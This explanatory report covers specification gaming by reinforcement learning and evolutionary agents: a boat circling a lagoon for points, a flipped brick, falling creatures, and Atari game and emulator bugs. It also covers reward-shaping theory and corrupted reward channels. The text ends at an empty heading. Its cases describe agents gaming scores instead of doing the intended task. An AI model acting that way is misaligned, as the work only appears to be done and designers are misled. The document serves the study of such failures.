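# Simulator and game bugs discovered by reinforcement learning and evolutionary agents

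## How trial-and-error learners are trained, and where the cases come from

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms are methods for improving a computer program at a task through repeated attempts. A designer writes a rule that scores every attempt, and the method keeps changing the program in whatever way raises the score. Researchers have trained programs this way to play video games, steer simulated robots and configure electronic circuits.

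Trial-and-error learners sometimes get a high score by satisfying the stated objective but not the intended one, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. One program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. A simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In many such cases, the behaviour depended on a property of the game or simulator that the designers did not know about.

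### One task, two ways of training

A task with two toy bricks shows how the training works. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that Popov and colleagues published in 2017. The designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one.

The environment is everything the learner acts in and is scored by. Here that means the simulated table, arm and bricks, the program that works out how they move, and the lines of code that compute the score. The policy is the rule that turns what the learner observes (say, the positions of the arm and the bricks) into an action (how to move each joint). It is usually a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, decide what it does. One run of the task, from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out, is an episode. At each step of an episode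 the environment returns a number, the reward. If an episode has T steps, its total is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose average G is highest.

At first the policy moves the arm more or less at random. The training program runs a batch of episodes and records, for each action, how much reward followed in the rest of the episode. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely in similar situations. It repeats this with the updated policy, sometimes for millions of steps.

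This loop works poorly when reward is rare. If the arm earned reward only when the red brick sat on the blue one, a policy moving at random would almost never earn any, and the training program would have almost no successes to reinforce. Designers therefore reward a measure that rises before the task is complete, or they use reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate steps. In the Lego task, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick.

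If each brick has height *h*, the red brick's bottom face is at height *h* both when the brick rests on the blue one and when it lies upside down on the table. The measure is therefore the same for both outcomes. Turning a brick over is much easier than gripping it, lifting it and setting it down on another, so the arm learned to turn the brick over.

An evolutionary algorithm could train the same arm. It would start with perhaps a hundred controllers with random weights, run each for an episode and use a fitness function to give it a single number, its fitness. It would then discard the controllers with low fitness, copy those with high fitness, make small random changes to the copies and repeat the process. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this to horse breeding, where a breeder who wants speed mates the fastest animals. They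 give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

Evolution strategies are closely related but keep one network instead of a population. They add random changes to its weights, score each variant and move the network towards the variants that did best. An evolutionary method usually uses only the total score for a whole episode, so it doesn't record how much each movement contributed. It could still have learned to flip the brick, because flipping scores just as well under either method.

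Some evolutionary experiments have no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs that compete for processor time or memory. The programs that copy themselves successfully persist. The experimenter still has expectations about what will evolve, but the organisms have no access to those expectations.

Both methods work from the score alone, so the designer's intention affects training only as far as the designer has built it into the environment and its scoring code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything put back where it belongs. The robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it also earns reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

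Animals trained with rewards can exploit them too. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler paid it in fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces, which earned it more fish. An animal trainer can notice this and change the reward rule on the spot, but the designer of a learning program has to write the objective beforehand.

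People who write an environment can still be surprised by what happens in it. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a standard result of computer science, that for many programs the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. They also warn about hindsight. The flipped brick looks obvious once described, but it was not obvious to the people who wrote the reward.

Whether the flipped brick counts as a failure depends on what the experiment was for. Krakovna and colleagues write that if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, it does not matter how the agent got its score, and an unexpected route to a high score is a good sign. If somebody wants bricks stacked, the flip is a problem, and the fault lies in how the task was written rather than in the algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm can make this problem worse, because it may find an intricate route to a high score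 that a weaker one would miss. They also say they have no objective test for telling a bad surprise like the flipped brick from a welcome one like "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which startled experts and proved pivotal in the game.

### Loopholes and bugs

An environment flaw is any property of the environment that rewards the agent for behaviour its designers did not intend. An exploit is behaviour that gains reward from such a flaw. There are two kinds of flaw, which people find and repair differently.

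In a scoring loophole, all the code works as written, but the score does not track the task. The Lego reward is an example. The simulator moved the brick correctly, and the program correctly measured the height of the brick's bottom face, but that height was a poor indicator of whether the brick was stacked.

In an implementation bug, the code does something its programmers did not intend. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind maintains, includes an example from a different block-stacking task. The agent had to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. It learned to exploit a bug in the environment by pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active without any contact. A careful reader could have predicted the flipped brick from the Lego reward, but nobody could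 have predicted the stuck sensor from a description of this task's rules, because the rules as described did not allow it.

Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments, but they define flawed environments more narrowly than this report does. Flawed rewards require a change in what the agent is rewarded for, while in flawed environments the reward is reasonable and the designers have to fix a glitch or enforce a rule they had left unstated. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because reward and rules together make up the task.

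Two of the cases Dharna and colleagues describe show how fuzzy the line is between a flaw in the environment and a flaw in the reward. In a set of battle tasks built on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over, and the rewards rose. Samvelyan and colleagues, who built the tasks, changed how the boundary worked, so Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment. They say the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the builders had instead subtracted reward for leaving the area. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever across a field that had no edge. The designers added both walls and a penalty for straying, and Dharna and colleagues concede that the case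 could have gone in either category.

The endless field was a scoring loophole by the definitions above, because the code worked correctly but the designers had not put in a boundary. Dharna and colleagues, however, list it under environments.

The distinction between a loophole and a bug depends on what the programmers intended, and often nobody has asked them. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent learned to make a key reappear. Krakovna's list describes this as a flaw in the emulator (the program that imitates the old console on a modern computer), but adds that it may have been a deliberate feature of the game.

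Krakovna and colleagues put less weight on the bug itself. They treat it as a false assumption by the designers about how their simulated world works, which an agent can exploit just as it can exploit a badly chosen reward. They imagine a system for directing traffic whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes. This seems to capture what the two kinds of flaw have in common. It is still useful to tell them apart, because rewriting the reward would not fix a faulty collision detector, and debugging the simulator would not have got the Lego bricks stacked.

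### Three collections and how researchers made them

For a long time these stories circulated mostly by word of mouth. When an evolutionary run exploited a bug, the researcher fixed the bug, ran the experiment again, and reported the run that worked. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers tended to see such results as a frustrating distraction from the question they were studying. The experimenter's surprise also doesn't suit the impersonal style of a scientific paper. So the stories were told for comic relief in conference talks, where details change with retelling and nobody can check them.

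Lehman and Clune, with Dusan Misevic, set out to get them written down. They sent a call to the mailing lists of researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who had done the experiments told the stories themselves and became co-authors. The collection appeared in 2018 and a journal version followed in 2020. It has four categories:

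- misspecified fitness functions, where the experimenter asked for something other than what they thought they were asking for;
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploited a hardware or software bug that nobody had known about;
- results that exceeded what the experimenter thought evolution could produce;
- convergence with biology, where evolution in a computer arrived at a solution also found in nature.

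Misspecified fitness functions correspond closely to scoring loopholes, and unintended debugging to implementation bugs. The other two categories are mostly about pleasant surprises, so the figure of 32 includes cases that are not environment flaws.

Krakovna's list has a narrower subject, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and a looser method. She started it in April 2018 with about 30 examples, merging several other people's lists, and she takes new submissions through a public form. By April 2020 it had around 60 examples. The copy mentioned above is undated and has 62, the newest from 2021, and the list may have grown since.

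Each row gives a short description, the original source and the person who passed it on. Many of the sources are published papers, but others include YouTube videos, a comment on the forum Hacker News and a tweet by somebody whose robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the rear. Fourteen of the 62 rows come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so the two together contain fewer than 94 separate cases.

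*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is a sequel to the 2018 collection and extends it from evolution to machine learning in general. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its authors. They put out a call on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers they thought had a story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. The call asked for any case in which an AI system had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Including submitters as co-authors had caused trouble the first time, so they credited contributors by name instead.

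The result is 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They fall into five overlapping groups:

| Group | Anecdotes |
|---|---|
| Superhuman or optimal play | 4 |
| Exploits of reward and score functions | 6 |
| Exploits of weaknesses in the environment | 6 |
| Cases involving large language models and other foundation models | 6 |
| Scientific discovery | 4 |

Dharna and colleagues count 16 of the 26 cases as new and take the other ten from interviews, blog posts and papers. Some of the 16 had never appeared in print, such as a first-hand account of the StarCraft agents that ran off the field. Earlier publications had partly described others, and a researcher supplied further details. One of these, an image-translation network that hid information in its output, was the subject of a 2017 paper and was already in Krakovna's list. At least five of the ten public cases were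 also in that list, including the boat race.

Dharna and colleagues also left out most staged demonstrations. If researchers build a scenario to test whether a model will blackmail somebody, and it does, the result may be important, but the test was designed to look for that behaviour. They wanted behaviour that turned up while researchers were trying to do something else, and made one exception, for a safety test of GPT-4.

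## Scores that pay for something other than the task

### The boat race

The story of the boat that circled a lagoon comes from a single blog post, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had begun to train agents on games through Universe, its software for training and measuring them. One of these was the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route.

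OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timed so that it hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than a boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI reports no fault in the game's code, so this was a scoring loophole.

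In its short post, OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or say how many agents it trained, how many of them ended up in the lagoon, or how long an episode lasted. Circling may therefore have been the usual result of training on this game, or it may have happened in only one run. The 20 percent is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the human players were trying to win races or collect points. If they were racing, the figure is weak evidence of how well the agent steered. There appears to be no other public account that could settle these points. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a register of AI failures, classifies the race as a problem of "Specification" and lists OpenAI's post as its only report.

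Later writers also describe the reward differently. Krakovna and colleagues call it "a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track" and cite it as an example of badly designed shaping. This wording suggests that somebody added a bonus for the blocks to an existing reward for finishing. OpenAI describes no such addition and says the reward was the game's own score, which came from the targets. Its account is the better evidence because it ran the experiment. The two descriptions are similar if the game's makers put the targets along the route to draw players round it, as a shaping reward would, but the difference still affects which repairs could have worked.

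### When circling beats finishing

An example with invented numbers shows when circling in the lagoon scores more than finishing the race. Suppose a boat reaches the mouth of the lagoon with T seconds left before the time limit. One circle takes τ = 6 seconds and earns p = 30 points, ten for each target. Driving on to the finishing line takes D = 90 seconds, earns W = 600 points and ends the episode. For simplicity, assume the boat receives all 600 points at the line.

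In T seconds the boat can complete about T/τ circles. Circling therefore earns more than finishing when

p × T/τ > W, or T > W × τ/p

With these numbers, the threshold is 600 × 6/30 = 120 seconds. A boat with 100 seconds left scores more by finishing, but with 300 seconds left it scores much more by circling. If each circle earned twice as many points or took half as long, the threshold would fall to 60 seconds. Since the boat needs 90 seconds to finish, circling would then score more in every episode long enough for the boat to finish.

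Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t seconds from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. The finish is then worth W × γᴰ. Circling with no time limit is worth

p × (γ^τ + γ^2τ + γ^3τ + …) = p × γ^τ / (1 − γ^τ)

| Time left | Discount factor per second | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|---|
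| 100 seconds | none | 600 | 480 |
| 300 seconds | none | 600 | 1,500 |
| 100 seconds | 0.99 | 243 | 299 |
| no limit | 0.99 | 243 | 483 |

With 100 seconds left, finishing is worth more without discounting, but circling the lagoon is worth more with it, because the points for circling start to arrive after six seconds and the points for finishing arrive after 90. Discounting can also favor finishing. It limits even endless circling to 483 points, so if the finish line were ten seconds away instead of 90, finishing would be worth 543 points and would be the better choice with any amount of time left.

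The comparison leaves out mixed strategies. With 300 seconds left and no discounting, a boat could circle for 210 seconds and then head for the finish line, which would earn 1,650 points. The policy would need some way to track the remaining time to do this.

A designer who had timed a circle of the lagoon could have done this sum before training began. But someone who thinks of CoastRunners as a race has little reason to look at the lagoon as a place to collect points.

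### Bonuses that cancel round a loop

Agents were going in circles for reward long before CoastRunners. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment published by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, in which an agent was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

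Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, for instance a higher number the closer the bicycle is to the goal. A move from state s to state s' then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the bonus

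F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. A move that raises the potential earns a bonus, and a move back costs the same amount. Suppose the agent goes round a closed loop of states, s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → s₁. Its bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

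Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that can stand at any of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. It loses 1 point for each step along the row and gains 100 for the step into the goal. A designer who wants to speed up learning adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can earn more this way than by reaching the goal.

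Suppose the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. The agent still earns 2 points for a step forward but loses 4 for a step back, so going forward and back loses it 2 points, the same as before there was any bonus.

The factor γ in the formula makes the same cancellation work with discounting. Over n steps from a starting state s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode goes on indefinitely and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's total equally and cannot change which policy is best.

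Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer can assume more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form.

The guarantee concerns which policy is best, and a learner may still take a long time to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies learners that estimate the future reward for each state and action. It proves that adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as raising the learner's initial estimates by Φ. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct, whereas an ordinary bonus, such as the 3 points for each step forward, remains part of the agent's reward throughout training. Wiewiora warns that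 a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

In a boat race that rewards finishing, the potential could be the distance covered along the course. A boat that circles in the lagoon returns to the same distance, so the bonuses cancel out. A bonus for targets could also take this form if the boat gained ten points for knocking a target over and lost ten when the target stood up again.

Potential-based shaping would not help if the game's score was the whole reward, as OpenAI describes it, because such shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. If that reward already favours circling in the lagoon, circling is still the best policy after the bonus is added, and OpenAI would have had to replace the reward. The right fix therefore depends on whether Krakovna and colleagues are correct to describe this as shaping.

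### Measures of speed and height

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world, evolving their bodies together with the networks that controlled them. Lehman and colleagues report that his fitness function for moving on land was a creature's average ground velocity over a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

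A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why taller bodies scored higher. If a stiff pole ten metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves five metres horizontally, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Height was probably also easier to find than a working gait, because a single random change can make a block longer, while a gait needs several joints to move in a coordinated way.

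Sims kept the speed measure but changed the start of the test. Each creature first went through a phase without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Its movement counted only after this phase, by which time any creature that was going to fall over had already fallen.

Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a video of "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Some of his swimming creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. The falling ones did not rely on such errors, since a real tower would also have moved sideways as it fell.

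Peter Krcah later built on this work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally, evolution produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was already high.

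To close this loophole, Krcah instead measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score almost nothing. The next results included some extremely tall creatures whose jumps had apparently improved almost tenfold.

When he watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a head of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the creature turned over. The creature's score was the height of its foot, because the foot was the block that had started lowest.

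Both of Krcah's measures rewarded tall bodies. The new one removed the advantage of standing tall, but a longer pole still lifted its foot higher when it turned over. A measure based on whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given this creature a low score, because its head was near the ground while its foot was in the air. Sims seems to have used a similar measure for his jumpers, since he describes measuring the height of a creature's lowest part. Krcah's new measure and this one are easy to confuse because their descriptions differ by only a few words.

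In a similar case, a simulated arm raised the bottom face of a red Lego brick by turning the brick over. The task comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov and colleagues trained the arm to reach for the brick, grasp it and stack it, and designed shaping rewards for these stages. The arm had nine degrees of freedom, including three in the fingers of its gripper.

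Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and its bottom face to line up with the blue brick's top face. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

Potential-based shaping might have helped here if the arm also earned a reward for stacking the brick properly. With the height of the brick's bottom face as the potential, turning the brick over would earn one bonus, and leaving it upside down would earn nothing more. Stacking it would earn the same bonus plus the reward for the finished stack. Krcah could not have used this method, because height was the goal of his experiment and he had no separate measure of a good jump.

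### Observed and intended reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put what these cases have in common into mathematical form. They give every state s two rewards. One is the reward the designers intend, which they call the true reward and write Ṙ(s). The other is the observed reward R̂(s), the number the agent actually receives. A corruption function C connects them:

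R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Where the score works correctly, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The term "corruption" also covers faulty sensors and agents that tamper with their own reward, although nothing had tampered with the score in CoastRunners. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the intended reward in the boat race might be based on the boat's final position or its finishing time, depending on what the designers wanted. Either way, the intended reward in the lagoon is zero, while the observed reward is high.

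They measure the damage by regret, which is how much intended reward a policy misses. If Ġ(π) is the total intended reward that policy π can expect to collect in a given time, then

regret of π = max over π' of [Ġ(π') − Ġ(π)]

where π' ranges over all policies. Suppose, in the invented example, that the designers intend a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for anything else. A boat that circles for 300 seconds collects 1,500 points of observed reward and no intended reward. Its regret is 1, the same as that of a boat that never leaves the start.

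Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and intended rewards always differ by less than some small amount, but rejected this because it fails in all the examples they started from. An agent can receive a high observed reward in a state whose intended reward is zero. The falling creatures and the flipped brick are also examples of this. A score may be accurate in nearly every state the designers have thought about and badly wrong in a few others, and training for observed reward pushes the policy towards those few.

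Everitt and colleagues then proved that a learner cannot, in general, work out for itself which rewards to distrust. If any intended reward and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. This is because an agent would observe the same rewards in a lagoon whose designers wanted boats to circle as in one whose designers hadn't foreseen that boats could.

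Limiting the number of corrupt states does not always solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues compared two idealised agents in environments with such a limit. One maximised observed reward, and the other used observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward, which it tried to maximise. Both had nearly the largest possible regret, the second because it could not tell which states were corrupt. To do better, it would need information about a state from something other than the reward it receives there, such as the judgement of a person who has watched the race.

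## Programming errors in Atari games and their emulator

Agents trained on old Atari games have earned points from programming errors, whereas the boat in the lagoon and the flipped brick earned their scores from code that worked as written. Some of the errors are in the games, which were written for a home console in the early 1980s. Others are in the emulator that runs the games on modern computers.

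### Atari games as a test bed

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013. ALE combines an emulator of the Atari 2600 console with an interface that sends the agent the screen image and a reward, and receives a joystick action in return. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next.

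Atari games are useful for testing learning programs because each one has a built-in score that can serve as the reward. Researchers can also try the same network and training method on dozens of games. OpenAI Gym, a library of tasks for learning programs, offered 55. Some games award points every few seconds, while others require hundreds of correct moves before awarding any. A team at Google DeepMind made the games popular with researchers in 2015 with a network that learned to play from the pixels, and researchers have compared scores on them ever since.

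The researchers had not written the games and knew them mainly as players. The original programmers had tested the games for people, who rarely play for days without a break or try millions of random joystick movements.

### A basic evolution strategy

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one that OpenAI had applied to Atari games in 2017. They called the simpler one the canonical evolution strategy and compared the two on eight games.

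Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights. It received the four most recent screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey, and had one output for each joystick action. The network took the action with the highest output and held it for several frames, usually four. Training went as follows:

1. Start with a network whose weights are random.
2. Make 798 copies, called offspring, and add different random noise to the weights of each.
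3. Let each copy play one episode and record its score.
4. Rank the copies by score and keep the top 50.
5. Replace the network's weights with a weighted average of those 50, and go back to step 2.

If θ stands for the current weights, σ for the size of the noise and εⱼ for the random numbers added to the copy in place j, then step 5 is

θ_new = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

The factors w₁ to w₅₀ add up to 1, and each wⱼ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j). The best copy therefore contributes 8.2 percent of the average, the tenth 3.4 percent and the fiftieth 0.02 percent.

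The update depends only on how the copies rank, so a copy that wins by ten points has the same influence as one that wins by a million. Each copy also plays only one episode per iteration, so a copy that finds a bug by chance can rank first even if it would usually do badly.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 798 offspring because they had 400 processors, kept one to test the current network and gave each of the others two offspring to evaluate. They trained three networks per game with each method, for ten hours each, which they label "5 hours" because training would have taken that long with twice as many processors. Each trained network then played 30 evaluation episodes, which began with a random wait of up to 30 steps that put the enemies and hazards in slightly different positions.

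The experiment was meant to compare the simple method with OpenAI's. In 24 comparisons, the simple method did significantly better in nine and worse in seven, and the other eight were ties. The experiment is best known, however, for two strategies that the simple method learned in one game.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and changes the colour of each one by landing on it. Changing them all completes the level. One of the enemies is a purple spring that chases the player.

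In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until the purple spring was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The spring followed and died, which earned the agent points. The agent then kept repeating this.

Two accounts explain why this could continue. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life with each jump, but killing the enemy gave it enough points to earn an extra life. Lehman and colleagues write that the game did not count the jump as a lost life, which they call a known bug. The exploit is an implementation bug in the second account, but in the first it is a scoring loophole, because the rules for points and extra lives worked as written and happened to make the trade worthwhile.

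Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-authored the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which cites their paper, so the collection's explanation may be a correction. But it doesn't mention the earlier explanation or give a reason for the difference. Watching the game's display of remaining lives during one of these jumps could show which explanation is correct.

In the other solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the next level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose quickly, to nearly a million points by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they do not know why. Lehman and colleagues add that the on-screen counter rolled over many times because it goes no higher than 99,999, and that the previous best score by a learning program was around 24,000.

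The agent could not do this reliably. In 22 of its 30 evaluation episodes it got a low score, although the weights were the same each time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report an average of 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, and it is possible to check whether these figures fit the description. Suppose that the eight successful episodes all scored H and the other 22 all scored L. Then

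(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) × √(8 × 22) / 30 = 433,050

The second equation puts H about 979,000 points above L. Substituting that into the first gives H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100, which fits "close to 1 million" and "low" very well.

The average of 263,242 points is therefore a misleading measure of how well the agent played, because probably no episode ended near that score, and a typical one ended at around 2,000. The other two networks trained by the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so without the bug the record-breaking network was probably the worst Q*bert player of the three.

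The agent's failures also suggest that the exploit depended on timing. The network always took the action with the highest output, so the evaluation episodes differed mainly in how long the agent had to wait at the start. It had probably learned a series of hops that triggered the bug only with some timings.

Finding the Q*bert bug did not show that the training method was good at Atari games in general. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most networks settled at the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They never learned to come up for air, which a human beginner works out in a few minutes. Even in Q*bert, only one of the three canonical runs in the main comparison reached the blinking platforms. The best of the three runs with OpenAI's method averaged 12,775 points, which is too low for any of them to have reached the platforms.

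Lehman and colleagues say that even the original developers of Q*bert did not know about the blinking platforms. However, those developers made the arcade game, and the Atari version was a separate program, so its errors may not have existed in the original.

### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a maze of rooms with keys, locked doors and traps. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at it because reaching each reward takes a long, exact sequence of moves. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) treated the game as a search problem first and used a neural network only later.

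The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and treats screens that then look identical as one "cell". For every cell it stores the best route so far, the score along that route and a saved copy of the emulator's state. The program picks a cell, restores the saved state and takes up to 100 random actions from there, adding any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route. It trains a network only in a second phase, after this search, using the best routes as demonstrations.

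The last room of a level is a treasure room with gems worth 1,000 points each. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a while, but a certain sequence of actions prevents this, and gems keep appearing for as long as the player stays. Some Atari enthusiasts already knew this bug as the "treasure room curse".

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, and 57 of the runs solved the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used the curse. Nearly every run that got far enough to use this bug did so, whereas the Q*bert bug had turned up in one training run.

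The rules of the archive probably contributed to this. An agent that stays in the treasure room keeps returning to the same few cells with a higher score each time, so each gem can lead the program to replace a cell's stored route. Replacing the route also resets some of the program's counts of how often it has explored from that cell. Because the program is more likely to choose cells with low counts, collecting a gem makes it more likely to return to the treasure room and collect another.

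Ecoffet and colleagues removed the affected routes before training the network so that these scores would not inflate their results. They discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive. A player under the curse cannot leave the treasure room, so a route that reached the next level could not have triggered the curse on the level before. The filter could miss a route that triggered the curse on the highest level reached, but this was unlikely to matter much here because only one of the 100 runs solved level 2.

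In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the search some information about the game: the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held. The program then strongly favored cells on the highest level it had reached, multiplying a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level the cell was behind. All 50 runs of this version solved at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring routes used the curse.

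The bug was still in the game and the gems were still worth 1,000 points each, but the search spent little time in old treasure rooms and earned more by finishing levels. How a learner explores can therefore affect whether an exploit appears in the results, even when the game and its scoring stay the same.

### Errors in the emulator

The same team found two further errors in ALE while preparing a later version of the program. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) report in *First return, then explore* that one of them kept scores from going above one million. They had to patch it to compare their agents with the human world record for Montezuma's Revenge, about 1.2 million. After the patch, the agents trained with knowledge of the game averaged 1,731,645 points.

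A rollover would explain such a ceiling. A six-digit counter goes from 999,999 back to zero, so if an agent with 999,900 points earns 200 more, the counter shows 100. An interface that computes reward as the change in score would report a loss of 999,800 points instead of a gain of 200. An agent trained on that reward would do best to stop scoring just below a million.

The published scores are consistent with some kind of ceiling. The search phase, run without knowledge of the games, averaged between 996,220 and 999,999 points in eight of the 55 games, including Asterix, Frostbite and Video Pinball, and above a million in none. Q*bert is one of the eight, with 999,975 points, compared with 26,172 for the best earlier algorithm. The search may have found the blinking platforms too, but this cannot be confirmed from the score alone.

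The other error affected what happened when the character died in Montezuma's Revenge. It mattered for a version of Go-Explore that returns to old cells by playing its way back instead of restoring a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues worked around the bug by ending each episode at the first death. They had already done this in 2019 because a character that dies reappears where it entered the room, and their code for tracking rooms could have mistaken that jump for a move into another room.

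| Behaviour or error | Where the error lies | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Luring the enemy off the pyramid in Q*bert | In the game, if it is an error at all | Reported it |
| Blinking platforms in Q*bert | Probably in the game; cause unknown | Reported it |
| Treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge | In the game | Removed the affected routes before training |
| Scores unable to pass one million | In ALE | Patched ALE |
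| Error connected with dying in Montezuma's Revenge | In ALE | Ended episodes at the first death |

How researchers handle an error depends on whether it is in ALE or in a game. They can correct ALE, and everyone who installs the new version gets the fix. A corrected game would differ from the one other people had used for comparison, so researchers usually leave the game unchanged and filter the results or change the rules of the episode.

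One way to tell a game bug from an emulator bug is to play the same joystick movements on an original console. If the bug appears there too, it must be in the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the blinking platforms an "in-game bug", but they report no such test and do not know the cause, so an emulator error remains possible. The test could also help explain the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge, whose cause is also uncertain.

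### Settings that made exploits easier to find

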